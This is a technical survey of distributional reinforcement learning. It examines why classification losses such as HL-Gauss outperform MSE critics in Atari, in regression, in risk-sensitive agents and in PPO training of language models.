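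In the deterministic games, both HL-Gauss and MSE also did better than C51. The MSE agent was a DQN trained with Adam that predicts only the mean. C51's headline scores in 2017 came from the same setting, games without sticky actions. Since a better-trained baseline removes C51's gain there, neither the cross-entropy loss nor the return distribution is needed to explain it. The advantage of cross-entropy that still needs explaining appears mainly when the game is random.

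### Learning the value of a fixed policy

Bellemare and colleagues suggested in 2017 that a classification loss might better handle the shifts in Q-learning's targets that a changing policy causes, but they did not test the idea.

Farebrother and colleagues compared HL-Gauss with MSE using offline SARSA, which takes the next action from the recorded data and so learns the value of the fixed policy that collected it. Most of the advantage HL-Gauss had over MSE with Q-learning disappeared. This is the strongest evidence that the benefit depends on something specific to Q-learning, because the SARSA and Q-learning agents had the same network and data.

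Changing from Q-learning to SARSA fixes the policy, but it also avoids two other problems. Q-learning takes the maximum over several uncertain predictions, which tends to pick values that are too high. In offline learning, the chosen action may also be one that never appears in the data for that state, so no recorded outcome corrects the error. Cross-entropy may therefore help with a moving policy, with overestimated values, or with both. The result also does not show that cross-entropy would stop helping if the targets were completely fixed, because SARSA's targets still depend on a network that is learning.

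A separate experiment on images changed the targets directly, and networks trained with cross-entropy adapted to the new targets better than those trained with MSE. In the preprint's abstract, Farebrother and colleagues attributed the benefits of cross-entropy primarily to how it handles noisy and moving targets. In the version published in 2024, they claimed only that it mitigates the problems these targets cause, which fits the evidence better.

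### The same loss in ordinary regression

Supervised regression has fixed targets. After seeing distributional agents succeed in games, Imani and White (2018) introduced the HL-Gauss loss for this setting in *Improving Regression Performance with Distributional Losses*. Models trained with it predicted more accurately than models trained with squared error. Imani and White looked for signs that the loss reduced overfitting or produced better features, but found more support for the explanation that it is easier to optimize.

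Their theoretical argument compares limits on the size of the gradient. Let $c_i$ be the target probability of bin *i*, $h_i$ the predicted probability, *y* the target number and *f* the prediction of an ordinary network. The limits are

$$\text{HL-Gauss: } (l+\lVert\phi\rVert)\sum_i |c_i-h_i| \qquad\qquad \text{squared error: } (l+\lVert\phi\rVert)\,|f-y|$$

Here φ is the list of features in the last hidden layer, and *l* limits how strongly the earlier weights affect the raw outputs. Both expressions have the same factor in front, so the comparison depends on the rest, which the table shows for bins one unit apart and a standard deviation of 0.75. These values are for a predicted distribution that has the same shape as the target but is centered on the wrong value.

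| Distance between prediction and target | 1 | 2 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| HL-Gauss | 0.82 | 1.64 | 2.00 |
| All probability in one bin | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| Squared error | 1 | 2 | 6 |

The limit grows with small errors and levels off for large ones under HL-Gauss, whereas a near miss counts as much as a large error when all the probability is in one bin.

Limiting the gradient cannot fully explain the gains in games, though, because DQN's Huber loss also limits the gradient and still did worse than MSE in Obando-Ceron and Castro's small environments.

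In *Investigating the Histogram Loss in Regression* (2024), Imani, Luedemann and colleagues followed up with a larger study on four datasets. They tested six possible reasons for the improvement, including better features, a smoother loss surface and robustness to corrupted targets. They concluded that the benefit comes from easier optimization, not from the extra information in a distribution. They also proved that HL-Gauss shifts the learned mean by at most half a bin width, provided the bins cover nearly all of the target distribution.

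Like the Atari experiments, these studies show that predicting a distribution can help even when its shape carries no useful information. They also show that cross-entropy can help when targets are fixed, although moving targets may account for much of the benefit in Q-learning. Cross-entropy produced more useful features on Atari, but Imani and White found no such benefit in regression.

The best shape for the target may also depend on the task. In *Neural Regression For Scale-Varying Targets* (2022), even targets with all the probability in one bin corrected some weaknesses of MSE on tabular, image and text data. Rounding to a single bin does less harm there than in Q-learning, where the rounding error carries into the next target. A wider target can still be better when the targets are fixed. Farebrother and colleagues trained transformers to reproduce the move values of the chess engine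 Stockfish, and those trained with HL-Gauss solved more chess puzzles than those trained with one-bin targets. That experiment did not include MSE.

### Critics that learn their own range

HL-Gauss needs a range of values before training. A range that is too narrow cuts off large returns, while one that is too wide leaves most of the bins unused and the rest coarse. Since returns usually rise as an agent improves, a range that suits the final policy may be too wide for the early ones.

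Chang, Osa and Harada (2026), in *Learning the Supports for Categorical Critic in Reinforcement Learning*, let the critic learn its range. Their starting point is an inequality that links HL-Gauss to squared error:

$$(Q-y)^2 \le 4M^2\,\mathrm{KL} + 2\,(\bar y-y)^2$$

Here *M* is the largest absolute value in the range, KL is the divergence between the target and predicted distributions, and *ȳ* is the mean of the target after conversion to bins. The factor in front of KL is 40,000 for a range from −100 to 100 and 400 for a range from −10 to 10. With a narrower range, the same cross-entropy therefore guarantees a smaller error in the value, as long as the range does not cut off the target.

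Their method, DySEL, adds a small network that outputs the two ends of the range. One part of its loss penalizes a wide range, and another penalizes any range that leaves out more than 0.5% of the Gaussian bump. Without the first penalty, the range grew out of control, because every target falls into the same bin when the range is wide enough. The network can then predict the right bin each time without learning anything about the value.

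Chang and colleagues tested DySEL on 11 simulated control tasks, with ten runs each. They built it on TD3, an actor-critic algorithm whose critic normally uses MSE. They compared it with ordinary TD3 and with TD3 using HL-Gauss on a fixed range from −100 to 100. Rewards in these tasks lie between 0 and 1 and the discount is 0.99, so returns lie between 0 and 100 and the lower half of the fixed range is unneeded.

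DySEL roughly matched fixed-range HL-Gauss on most tasks and clearly beat both baselines on some humanoid tasks. Some of the gain did not require a moving range. On two tasks, fixed-range HL-Gauss improved when it used DySEL's final range. DySEL's results are somewhat optimistic because Chang and colleagues tuned one setting separately for each task on the same runs they reported.

In two other comparisons, a finger-turning task and a hopper-balancing task, the loss itself seemed to be the problem, because neither version of HL-Gauss clearly improved on TD3 with MSE. Tarasov (2024), in *Is Value Functions Estimation with Classification Plug-and-Play for Offline Reinforcement Learning?*, found similar variation across offline algorithms. Switching to classification improved some algorithms on certain tasks but sharply reduced the performance of others. Cross-entropy is therefore not a reliable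 replacement for MSE in every critic, and the range and the underlying algorithm affect whether it helps.

### Statistical benefits and quantile methods

Even if the loss explains most of C51's gain, learning a return distribution may have other advantages. Farebrother and colleagues say that their findings do not contradict the theorems of Wang and colleagues or of Rowland and colleagues, because the statistical benefits in that work do not depend on cross-entropy or bins.

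This is clearer for Rowland and colleagues, whose quantile learner uses neither. Wang and colleagues' maximum-likelihood algorithm in effect minimizes cross-entropy, and its small-loss advantage does not require a distribution. Its faster learning when returns vary little is more likely to come from the distribution itself. The Atari tests do not show that pattern, since C51 did worse than MSE when sticky actions were off. But those tests used ε-greedy agents with deep networks, which the theorem does not cover.

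Cross-entropy alone does not explain the results of quantile methods. QR-DQN and IQN don't use it, yet both had higher mean and median scores than C51 on the original Atari benchmark. Farebrother and colleagues did not test a quantile agent. A broader explanation, that any loss that limits the effect of large errors helps, would also cover quantile losses. But it would predict a benefit from the Huber loss, which did worse than MSE when both used Adam.

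The missing experiment is an Atari comparison between a standard quantile agent and one that keeps the same outputs and loss but builds every target from the next state's mean. HL-Gauss made the equivalent change to C51. In Rowland and colleagues' tabular version, the learner with mean-based targets generally did worse, whereas HL-Gauss did better than C51. The Atari comparison, with the same optimizer and learning rate for both agents, would show whether the benefit of the full distribution carries over to deep networks.

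## Measurements of what the networks represent

The Atari tests suggest that cross-entropy is the main source of C51's gain, but they don't show how the loss helps. It could make training steadier, or it could teach the network better features, which is the auxiliary-task explanation. Features are the outputs of the last hidden layer, which the output layer combines into predictions. In the 2019 control tasks, a distributional agent gained only when it could train its earlier layers, which is some evidence for the feature explanation.

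### How extra outputs could improve the features

A value network with one output predicts $V(s) = \phi(s)^\top w$, where φ(*s*) is the list of features for a state and *w* holds the weights of the output layer. When the network trains on a target *y*, the signal that reaches the features is

$$\Delta\phi(s) \propto (y - V(s))\,w$$

The error sets the size of this signal, which always points along *w* or in the opposite direction. DQN has one set of weights per action, so its features receive signals along only as many directions as there are actions.

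A categorical head has separate weights $w_i$ for each bin. If the target probability is $p_i$ and the predicted probability is $h_i$, the signal is

$$\Delta\phi(s) \propto \sum_i (p_i - h_i)\,w_i$$

Its direction depends on which bins are wrong. Since the errors sum to zero, 51 bins allow up to 50 independent directions for each action.

The extra outputs can also teach the network to separate states that have the same mean return. Suppose state A always leads to a return of 5, and state B leads to 0 or 10 with equal chances. A scalar head that predicts 5 for both has no average error, so training doesn't push their features apart. If a categorical head with bins at 0, 5 and 10 predicts (0.25, 0.5, 0.25) for both, the errors are (−0.25, 0.5, −0.25) in A and (0.25, −0.5, 0.25) in B, so training pushes their features in opposite directions. The network has to learn what distinguishes the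 two states, which may help later if the policy changes and their means diverge.

HL-Gauss also provides the extra directions, but like a two-hot head, it separates A from B only if the randomness comes in the next step. Comparing its features with C51's therefore tests whether separating states like A and B matters. Neither effect can occur if the features are frozen, as in a reward model that trains only a new output layer on a fixed language model.

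### Features learned from many random value targets

In *On The Effect of Auxiliary Tasks on Representation Dynamics*, Lyle and Rowland (2021) worked out which features a network learns when many outputs share them. They collected the features in a matrix Φ, with one row per state and one column per feature, and treated temporal-difference learning as a continuous process. To make the equations solvable, they fixed the output weights at random initial values and let the number of outputs grow to infinity.

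If every output predicts the same value function and the environment gives no reward, the features follow

$$\frac{d\Phi}{dt} = -(I - \gamma P)\,\Phi$$

where *P* contains the probabilities of moving from each state to each other state. Some patterns of values across states, the eigenvectors of *P*, keep their shape when averaged over the next state and only shrink by a factor λ. In the features, such a pattern decays at rate 1 − γλ. With γ = 0.9, after 10 units of time 15% of a pattern with λ = 0.9 remains, but only 0.4% of one with λ = 0.5. The features therefore align with patterns that vary slowly as the agent moves around. This is useful information about the environment, and the network picks it up without any reward. But all the patterns are shrinking, so the features also approach zero.

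The outcome changes if each output predicts the return for its own randomly drawn reward function. The features then settle at

$$\Phi_\infty = (I - \gamma P)^{-1} Z$$

where *Z* is a matrix of Gaussian noise. Each feature becomes the value function of a random reward, so the features do not vanish even if the real reward is always zero. Lyle and Rowland also proved that the leading patterns in these features are the best ones for predicting the value of an unknown reward, if that reward is independent Gaussian noise in each state.

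The theorem makes a strong assumption that the output weights are fixed. When the researchers also trained the weights, in a small grid world with 10 features and 20 outputs, a feature first resembled a smooth pattern but later converged to the least smooth one. Unlike random value targets, the outputs of C51 and QR-DQN all describe returns from the same reward. The theorem supports the idea that varied targets improve features, but it does not show that a return distribution is varied enough to do so.

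Lyle and Rowland added random-reward predictions to Double DQN and compared the resulting agent with several others, including QR-DQN, on five Atari games and a version of Pong that hides the points the opponent scores. The random-reward agent generally did well where rewards were sparse, particularly on Montezuma's Revenge. The added predictions also improved performance in games with frequent rewards, where the researchers had expected them to hurt, although training was unstable on Seaquest.

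### Losing the capacity to learn

A value network has to fit a long series of targets as the policy improves. Lyle, Rowland and Dabney (2022), in *Understanding and Preventing Capacity Loss in Reinforcement Learning*, tested whether fitting earlier targets makes later ones harder to learn. They trained networks on 1,000 images of handwritten digits, using the outputs of a randomly initialized network as targets, and replaced the targets 30 times. Given the same number of steps, small networks fitted each new set less well, while networks with about a million parameters improved. They also trained saved DQN, QR-DQN and Rainbow networks from Atari on random targets, and in most games the later checkpoints fitted these targets modestly less well than earlier ones.

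They also measured feature rank, which is roughly the number of independent directions in which the features vary from state to state. To compute it, they formed a matrix from the features of 5,000 sampled states and counted the singular values above a small threshold. If the features are zero in every state, the rank is zero and any new output layer would give the same output for every state.

The rank fell consistently only in games with sparse rewards, and it fell the most in QR-DQN, so more outputs do not always produce better features. Until the agent finds a reward, all of QR-DQN's outputs have a target of zero. With 200 quantiles and 18 actions, there are 3,600 outputs, each with different initial weights, and the easiest way to bring them all to zero is to shrink every feature. Hidden units that then output zero for every state can stop receiving gradients, so they may not recover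 when a reward appears.

In this situation, C51's outputs do not all have the same target, because the target probability is 1 for the bin at zero and 0 for the others. This might help explain why C51 far outscored QR-DQN on Venture and Private Eye. But a categorical head does not prevent loss of rank, since Rainbow has one and also lost rank in most games after the first 10 million frames.

Lyle and colleagues then tried to protect the features during training by adding ten outputs to the network, with a penalty for departing from a scaled-up copy of their initial values. Rainbow improved on average over 57 games, mostly on those where it had been well below human level, though it got worse on a few, such as Asteroids. Double DQN began to score on Montezuma's Revenge, where it had previously earned nothing. Attaching the features of a random network did not help, so the benefit came from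 how the penalty changed learning throughout the network. This experiment is better evidence of cause than a correlation between rank and score, but the added outputs contained no information about returns.

### Fitting future value functions

Dabney, Barreto and colleagues (2020) argued in *The Value-Improvement Path* that features should suit the whole series of value functions an agent passes through, because features that fit only the current one may fit the next one poorly. They saved each agent's network every 2 million frames on 57 Atari games. They then used linear regression on the features from one checkpoint to predict the values from checkpoints up to 30 million frames earlier or later.

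The baseline was Double DQN, and each of the other agents had an auxiliary task. Two of these tasks had the network keep predicting values from earlier in training, either for past policies or for mixtures of past estimates. Both produced features that fitted future value functions better, and adding such a task roughly doubled the baseline's mean and median scores. For these two agents, the correlation between the error on future values and later performance was −0.995 and −0.895. It was −0.518 for Double DQN and not significant for agents whose tasks came from random rewards. The researchers acknowledge that an agent that plays better may also have better features for other reasons.

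The feature measurements did not include a distributional agent, but Dabney and colleagues suggested two ways in which predicting a distribution could have a similar effect:

- A learned distribution can store old targets. If the target for a state rises from 4 to 5 to 6 as the policy improves, a distribution that moves towards each target in small steps has some probability on all three values. Its quantiles then record past value estimates, even if the environment is deterministic.
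- The extreme quantiles may change little from one policy to the next. If every policy gives each action some probability, the best and worst possible returns are the same for all of them. If the quantile at level τ changes by at most β per unit of τ, two policies' quantiles differ by at most 2β min(τ, 1 − τ). That is 0.1β at level 0.05 and β at the median.

The bound in the second argument is probably loose in Atari. The luckiest possible sequence of actions is extremely unlikely in a long game, so the quantiles rise steeply near the top level and β is large. Even the outer quantiles that QR-DQN learns could then change a lot.

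### New output layers on frozen Atari features

Farebrother and colleagues compared features across losses more directly. They trained networks on Atari for 200 million frames, froze everything up to the last hidden layer, and learned a new policy from scratch with a single linear layer on top. This linear probe is a standard test of whether features contain the information a new task needs. Policies played better with features from the cross-entropy agents than with those from the MSE agent, and best with HL-Gauss features.

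HL-Gauss did best, so better features do not seem to require distinguishing all states that have the same mean return. The extra gradient directions and steadier training could still matter.

Two things complicate this reading. Each network had learned from its own play, so the better agents may have seen more of each game and learned features for situations that the MSE agent rarely reached. The preprint also does not say which loss trained the new layer. If each probe used its network's original loss, part of the advantage could come from the probe.

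### Targets that grow during training

Farebrother and colleagues' other test removed the agent altogether. A network had to predict a number from a photograph in CIFAR-10, a standard image dataset, with the target

$$y = \sin\big(10^5 f(x)\big) + b$$

where *f* is a randomly initialized network. The factor of 10⁵ makes the targets close to random, so the network has to memorize them. The offset *b* rose from 0 to 32 in steps of 8, imitating values that grow as a policy improves. Each stage had a new *f* and lasted 5,000 training steps.

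On average over 30 runs, the network trained with MSE became slower at fitting each new set of targets. The networks trained with two-hot and HL-Gauss reached about the same error at every offset, and HL-Gauss did better than two-hot. The researchers concluded that classification preserves plasticity, the ability to keep learning.

The CIFAR-10 test makes the targets larger as it changes them, and larger targets can slow training with MSE even when they stay fixed. When Imani and colleagues trained networks to fit a sine wave with a fixed offset of 0, 1 or 10, MSE converged more slowly at larger offsets, while HL-Gauss was unaffected. Training a freshly initialized network directly at an offset of 32 would show how much of the CIFAR-10 result comes from earlier training.

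### Why regression gave a different answer

Imani and White found no sign in 2018 that HL-Gauss improves features in ordinary regression, and the 2024 follow-up reached the same conclusion. In the main experiment, networks predicted the position of a CT scan slice in the body. The researchers froze the features learned with one loss and trained a new output layer with the other. They also tried both losses on the same random features. The table gives the mean absolute error on test data from the 2024 paper:

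| Output layer trained with | Features from MSE | Features from HL-Gauss | Random features |
|---|---|---|---|
| MSE | 0.176 | 2.537 | 9.305 |
| HL-Gauss | 0.187 | 0.098 | 2.727 |

An MSE output layer had more than ten times its usual error when it used features learned with HL-Gauss, which suggests that those features are not generally better. On random features, which neither loss could improve, HL-Gauss still had less than a third of MSE's error.

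The table also shows that each output layer did best on the features trained with it. An HL-Gauss layer had about half the error on HL-Gauss features that it had on MSE features. HL-Gauss features are therefore not better for every purpose, but they may still be better for a categorical head. The gap on random features need not come from easier optimization, because an HL-Gauss layer with 100 bins and a softmax can represent more functions of the same features than a single weighted sum can. With frozen features, both training problems are convex, so enough training would bring each layer close to its own best solution.

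Other tests addressed the auxiliary-task explanation more directly:

- A network predicted the mean with MSE and the distribution as a side output. Giving the side output more weight did not improve the mean prediction.
- Predicting higher powers of the target as extra tasks helped little.
- In the 2018 paper, an MSE network with 100 outputs for the same target, each with different initial weights, barely improved on one with a single output. This was true even when the researchers picked the best output using the test data.

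The regression results may differ from the Atari results partly because the features are used differently. In regression they serve one fixed target, whereas in Q-learning they have to support value functions that the agent has not reached yet. Training with MSE could damage features over a series of changing targets but not with a fixed one. Cross-entropy features would then look better on Atari because they deteriorate less, and regression would show no difference. Farebrother and colleagues likewise suggest that the benefit may be specific to temporal-difference learning.

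The two findings may also appear to conflict because of how the features were probed. The random-feature results show that changing the output layer's loss can change the error severalfold on identical features. If the Atari probes used different losses, the findings may not conflict.

### Separating better features from steadier training

Even a fair probe would not show why the features differ. Steadier gradients could produce both better features and higher scores, in which case the features would result from good optimization rather than cause it.

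A controlled experiment could train every network on the same recorded games, so that no agent benefits from having seen more. Each network would have a scalar head trained with MSE and a categorical head trained with HL-Gauss. One head would send gradients into the shared layers, and either the same head or the other would supply the bootstrapped targets and choose actions, which gives four combinations. The gain comes through the features if performance depends mainly on which head trains the shared layers, and from the output layer if it depends mainly on which head supplies the values.

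Features can become tuned to the head they were trained with, so the final probe should be the same for every network. It should be a small nonlinear network trained with the same loss on the same data.

A further version would train the features with MSE but rescale each sample's gradient to the length that the HL-Gauss gradient would have. The gradient from the scalar head would still follow one direction per action, but its size would no longer grow with the error. If these features did as well as HL-Gauss features in the probe, controlling gradient size would be enough to explain the improvement. If they did worse, the additional directions would be the more likely cause. Adding C51 with the same smoothing as HL-Gauss would then test whether the return distribution improves the features further.

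## Experiments in which agents act on risk

Unlike optimization and better features, sensitivity to risk concerns how an agent uses its predictions.

### Action selection in the benchmarked agents

C51 chooses the action with the highest mean return, both in play and in its training targets. QR-DQN does the same in *Distributional Reinforcement Learning with Quantile Regression*. IQN can take risk into account when choosing actions, but Dabney and colleagues used its risk-neutral version for the 57-game benchmark. A preference for safe or risky actions therefore cannot explain the published gains of any of these agents.

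The spread could still matter indirectly by changing the means that the agent learns, for example through C51's cap on returns. Suppose one action always returns 9 and another returns 4 or 16 with equal chances. The second has the higher mean, 10, but C51 counts 16 as 10 and so learns a mean of 7. It therefore picks the first action, as a risk-averse agent would. Returns above 10 were common in the Rainbow experiments, so this effect probably occurs in real games. But QR-DQN and IQN far outscored DQN without a cap.

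Bellemare and colleagues suggested another indirect effect, based on a moment in Space Invaders. Three of the actions made the agent fire too early and eventually lose, and C51 gave these actions a substantial probability of a zero return. They argued that C51 succeeds because it represents losing and surviving as separate outcomes instead of averaging them into a return that never occurs. An agent that acts on the mean benefits from this separation only if it makes the means more accurate. Rowland and colleagues' tabular experiments show that separating outcomes can improve the means when quantiles are used. For C51 the separation seems unnecessary, since HL-Gauss averages over later outcomes and scored higher.

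### Risk-averse and risk-seeking versions of IQN

IQN estimates the return at any probability level τ, so changing which levels it averages changes its attitude to risk. A distortion function β maps each uniformly drawn level to a new one, and the agent picks the action with the highest distorted expectation:

$$Q_\beta(s,a) = \mathbb{E}_{\tau\sim U(0,1)}\big[Z_{\beta(\tau)}(s,a)\big]$$

Here $Z_{\tau}(s,a)$ is the τ-quantile of the return. Setting β(τ) = τ gives the ordinary mean. Setting β(τ) = ητ restricts the quantile levels to between 0 and η and gives the conditional value at risk, or CVaR(η), which is the average return in the worst fraction η of cases.

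Unlike a low quantile, CVaR depends on how bad the worst cases are. Suppose an action returns 0 with probability 0.2 and 10 otherwise. Its mean is 8, and its 0.25-quantile is 10, which doesn't reflect the chance of returning 0. The worst quarter of cases combines a 0.2 probability of returning 0 with a 0.05 probability of returning 10, so CVaR(0.25) is 0.05 × 10 / 0.25 = 2. An agent using CVaR(0.25) would prefer a certain return of 4 to this action.

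Dabney and colleagues compared several distortions on six Atari games: Asterix, Assault, Breakout, Ms. Pac-Man, Q\*bert and Space Invaders. They judged every version by its ordinary average score.

| Distortion | Levels the agent samples | Result compared with risk-neutral IQN |
|---|---|---|
| CVaR(0.1) | Only the lowest tenth | Much better in Asterix and Assault, somewhat worse in Q\*bert and Space Invaders |
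| A milder risk-averse setting | More from the low end | Much better in Asterix and Assault |
| Wang(1.5), risk-seeking | Half of them above 0.93 | Never better, and clearly worse in three games |
| Probability weighting (0.71) | Fewer near 0 and 1 | Almost the same |

The last setting uses a curve that psychologists fitted to human choices. People give extreme outcomes extra weight, but IQN applies the curve to the sampled quantile levels, which gives extremes less weight. The test therefore provides little evidence about human-like attitudes to risk. The mix-up may come from a formula in the paper that weights the quantiles by β instead of its inverse. For CVaR, that formula would give η times the mean, which ranks actions the same way the mean does.

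Surprisingly, an agent can raise its average score by ignoring the best 90% of its predicted returns. Dabney and colleagues left the reason open, but suggested that risk aversion may act as a rule of thumb for staying alive, which earns more points in many games. Another possibility is that risk aversion reduces Q-learning's overestimation. The risk-averse agent picks the next action by its low quantiles but builds the target from that action's whole distribution, so it is less likely to choose an action because its estimated mean is too high by chance. Double Q-learning similarly chooses an action with one estimate and evaluates it with another.

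Applying CVaR at each step also differs from maximizing the CVaR of the whole game. Suppose a game leads with equal probability to a prize of 20 or to a choice between a certain 4 and a gamble that yields 0 or 10 with equal probability. An agent that applies CVaR(0.5) at the choice takes the 4, because the worse half of the gamble is 0. But across the whole game, the worst half of outcomes are those that reach the choice. They average 4 with the safe option and 5 with the gamble, so the gamble gives the higher CVaR(0.5). *Risk-sensitive Actor-Critic with Static Spectral Risk Measures* (2025) is part of a line of work that optimizes the risk of the whole return.

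### Chance and ignorance

A return distribution describes randomness in the returns, not the agent's uncertainty, so it can be narrow even when the agent knows little. Suppose an agent has pulled one lever a million times and another once, and received 5 every time. A distribution fitted to each lever's results puts all its probability on 5, although the agent has good evidence about only the first lever.

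This is because the training loss is lowest when the prediction matches the distribution of observed returns, and it does not require a wide prediction where data are scarce. In a state the agent has never visited, the prediction depends on the network's initial weights and on how the network generalizes from other states.

During training, limited data can also widen the learned distribution. In *Distributional Reinforcement Learning for Efficient Exploration*, Mavrin, Zhang and colleagues start a quantile learner from a uniform distribution and feed it samples. If the samples are all the same, any spread left midway through training is estimation error, which disappears with more data. If the samples vary, that spread combines estimation error with real randomness, and its size does not show how much comes from each.

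### Exploration from the upper tail

An agent that can detect where its knowledge is poor can explore there. Mavrin and colleagues first show that the full spread of payoffs is a poor guide to where to explore. In their test, an agent chooses among ten slot-machine arms. The best arm's payoffs have a standard deviation of 1, and those of the other nine have a standard deviation of 5. An agent that adds a fixed multiple of the standard deviation to each mean keeps choosing the noisy arms, because their payoffs stay just as spread out however often it samples them.

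Their method, Decaying Left Truncated Variance (DLTV), makes two changes to this bonus. It uses only the upper half of the distribution, and it shrinks the bonus over time. With quantiles θ₁ to θ_N in increasing order, the agent picks

$$a = \arg\max_{a'}\Big(Q(s,a') + c_t\sqrt{\sigma_+^2(s,a')}\Big)$$

$$\sigma_+^2 = \frac{1}{2N}\sum_{i=N/2}^{N}\big(\theta_{N/2}-\theta_i\big)^2, \qquad c_t = c\sqrt{\frac{\log t}{t}}$$

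Quantiles of 1, 2, 4 and 10 give a σ₊ of 2.9. Their mirror image, 1, 7, 9 and 10, has the same ordinary variance but a σ₊ of 1.3, because most of its spread is on the low side.

The Atari experiments set *c* to 50. If *t* counts the agent's steps, the multiplier falls from about 1.5 after 10,000 steps to 0.06 when training ends at 10 million. It falls at the same rate in every state, so a room that the agent first reaches late in training gets almost no bonus. The schedule shrinks the bonus in the same way whether the uncertainty comes from chance or from the agent's ignorance.

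Mavrin and colleagues compared DLTV with QR-DQN on 49 Atari games, using three runs of 40 million frames per game. DLTV did better on 12 of 14 hard games, with a large gain on Venture, and collected 483% more reward on average. A few games can dominate such an average, but the median human-normalized score also rose significantly. On Venture, keeping the multiplier constant instead of decaying it made performance much worse.

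DLTV differed from its baseline in more than the exploration bonus. It dropped ε-greedy exploration entirely, so it no longer lost points to random moves, and it used a different learning rate. The printed algorithm also appears to use the bonus when choosing the next action for the training target, which would change the learned values as well as the exploration. *Variance Control for Distributional Reinforcement Learning* (2023) found that more accurate quantile and variance estimates made this kind of exploration more efficient, which is some evidence that the learned spread contains useful information.

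Later methods vary the agent's attitude to risk during training. *Distributional Active Inference* (2026) describes one method that gradually shifts the agent from risk-seeking to risk-averse, and another that picks the risk criterion at random so that the agent is not always optimistic in the same way.

### AlphaTensor's risk-seeking search

Risk-seeking hurt IQN in three games, but it makes sense when only the best attempt counts. *Discovering faster matrix multiplication algorithms with reinforcement learning* (Fawzi, Balog and colleagues, 2022) frames the search for these algorithms as a single-player game. The game starts with a tensor, a three-dimensional array of numbers, that represents the multiplication of two matrices. Each move subtracts a simple tensor that corresponds to one multiplication of numbers, and the player wins by reaching all zeros. The player loses a point for every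 move, which rewards shorter games and therefore faster algorithms.

AlphaTensor searches ahead through possible moves and uses a network to estimate the return from the positions it reaches. The network predicts eight quantiles of the return. AlphaTensor averages only those near the top, nominally those above the 75% level, whereas most agents would average all eight. Suppose one position always takes 50 more moves, while another takes 47 a quarter of the time and 54 otherwise. The first has the better mean return, −50 against −52.25, but the second has the better top quarter, −47 against −50. If the agent can play many games and keep the shortest, the second position is the better choice, because a bad game wastes only computing time.

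Fawzi and colleagues justify the choice by saying that the game is deterministic and that they want the best sequence of moves. They describe the distribution as the agent's belief about the tensor's rank, the smallest number of moves that could finish the game. Since the rank is a fixed number, the spread in such a belief would reflect only ignorance of its value. But the network learns from the lengths of games actually played, which vary because the agent samples its moves and because positions the network fails to distinguish can differ in difficulty. Much of this spread could remain however many games the agent played, as with the hidden timing of rewards in Pong.

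AlphaTensor found an algorithm that multiplies 4-by-4 matrices in arithmetic modulo 2 using 47 multiplications; the previous best used 49. It also reduced the number needed to multiply a 4-by-5 matrix by a 5-by-5 one in ordinary arithmetic from 80 to 76. It is unclear how much the risk-seeking value contributed to these results, because the published tests never replaced it with the mean. When Fawzi and colleagues replaced the quantile output with a categorical one, the best 4-by-4 algorithm in ordinary arithmetic needed 52 multiplications instead of 49, but that test concerns how the network represents the distribution.

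### The price of avoiding bad outcomes

An agent that acts on risk can pursue goals that a mean cannot express, whether or not learning the distribution improves its average score. *Value Flows* (2025) illustrates this with an 11-state task about when to replace a machine. Q-learning quickly found the policy with the highest expected return, which never replaces the machine and accepts a highly variable reward. It could not learn the different policy that has the best CVaR(0.1).

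Improving the worst cases can make the average result much worse. *Long-Run Conditional Value at Risk Reinforcement Learning* (2026) also studies a choice between retaining and replacing, but measures costs, so lower numbers are better. With Gaussian costs, the policy with the best CVaR lowered the average cost of the worst cases by 1.6%, from 15.47 to 15.22, compared with the policy that had the lowest mean cost, but it raised the mean cost by 35%, from 6.01 to 8.13.

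Whether the agent avoids the right dangers also depends on the reward. Mavrin and colleagues trained a DLTV agent in the driving simulator CARLA, then let it drive 1,000 episodes choosing actions by the mean and another 1,000 choosing by the 0.1-quantile. They reported the average distance between incidents, from which the approximate counts follow:

| | Acting on the mean | Acting on the 0.1-quantile |
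|---|---|---|
| Distance driven | 98.66 km | 104.69 km |
| Driving in the opposite lane | 73 | 23 |
| Collisions with pedestrians | 6 | 2 |
| Collisions with fixed objects | 28 | 0 |
| Collisions with cars | 64 | 150 |
| Average impact with cars | 1,079 | 497 |

By these counts, the low quantile barely changed the total number of incidents, which went from about 171 to 175, and collisions rose from about 98 to 152. Mavrin and colleagues nonetheless concluded that it made driving significantly safer on almost every measure. The reward subtracted one point for any infraction, so the agent had no reason to treat hitting a pedestrian as worse than crossing into the opposite lane. The low quantile made the agent cautious about losing points, which helps only to the extent that the points reflect how serious each infraction is.

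## Critics in language-model training

In games, the evidence mostly suggests that the gains came from the loss function rather than the return distribution. Language-model training is a way to test this outside games, because developers usually train PPO's critic with MSE. In the simplest setting, PPO gives each token an advantage, which is the final reward minus the critic's prediction just before that token. It then makes tokens with positive advantages more likely and tokens with negative advantages less likely.

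### HL-Gauss in PPO

*Start Classifying* (2026) replaces PPO's MSE critic with HL-Gauss and leaves the policy update unchanged. The main experiment trains Qwen2.5-Math-7B on about 17,000 competition problems. A program gives a reward of 1 if the final answer is correct and 0 if not. Without discounting, the expected return is the probability that the model will answer correctly. If the critic predicts 0.3 partway through a solution, the next token's advantage is 0.7 if the answer turns out right and −0.3 if it turns out wrong.

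The HL-Gauss critic outputs a probability distribution over 101 bins between −0.1 and 1.1, and PPO uses only the distribution's mean. The MSE baseline is strong and includes several recent improvements to PPO, such as training the critic for 30 steps before the policy starts to change.

The table shows results on five sets of competition problems, with 256 attempts at each problem. DAPO, an algorithm without a critic, had an average accuracy of 16.00%.

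| Critic | Output and target | Average accuracy | Problems solved at least once |
|---|---|---|---|
| MSE | One number | 15.88% | 38.48% |
| One-hot | 101 bins, all probability in the nearest one | 14.86% | 43.55% |
| Two-class | Probability of success | 15.50% | 45.67% |
| Two-hot | 101 bins, probability split between two | 17.55% | 45.00% |
| HL-Gauss | 101 bins, probability spread over about three | 18.74% | 48.06% |

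The one-hot critic has the same output layer as HL-Gauss and also trains with cross-entropy, but its average accuracy was lower than the MSE critic's. A larger output layer, with its extra gradient directions, is therefore not enough to raise accuracy. The two-class critic trains with binary cross-entropy, which has a proven advantage over squared error when the best policy has a low cost. This critic did not raise average accuracy either, so turning the problem into binary classification is also not enough.

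The return distribution cannot explain the gain, because the mean of a return that is either 0 or 1 determines the whole distribution.

All four classification critics did better than MSE in the last column, which is sensitive to progress on very hard problems. A model that solves a problem once in 1,000 attempts has a 23% chance of solving it at least once in 256. If the model improves to one success in 100 attempts, that chance rises to 92%, although its average accuracy on the problem rises by less than one percentage point.

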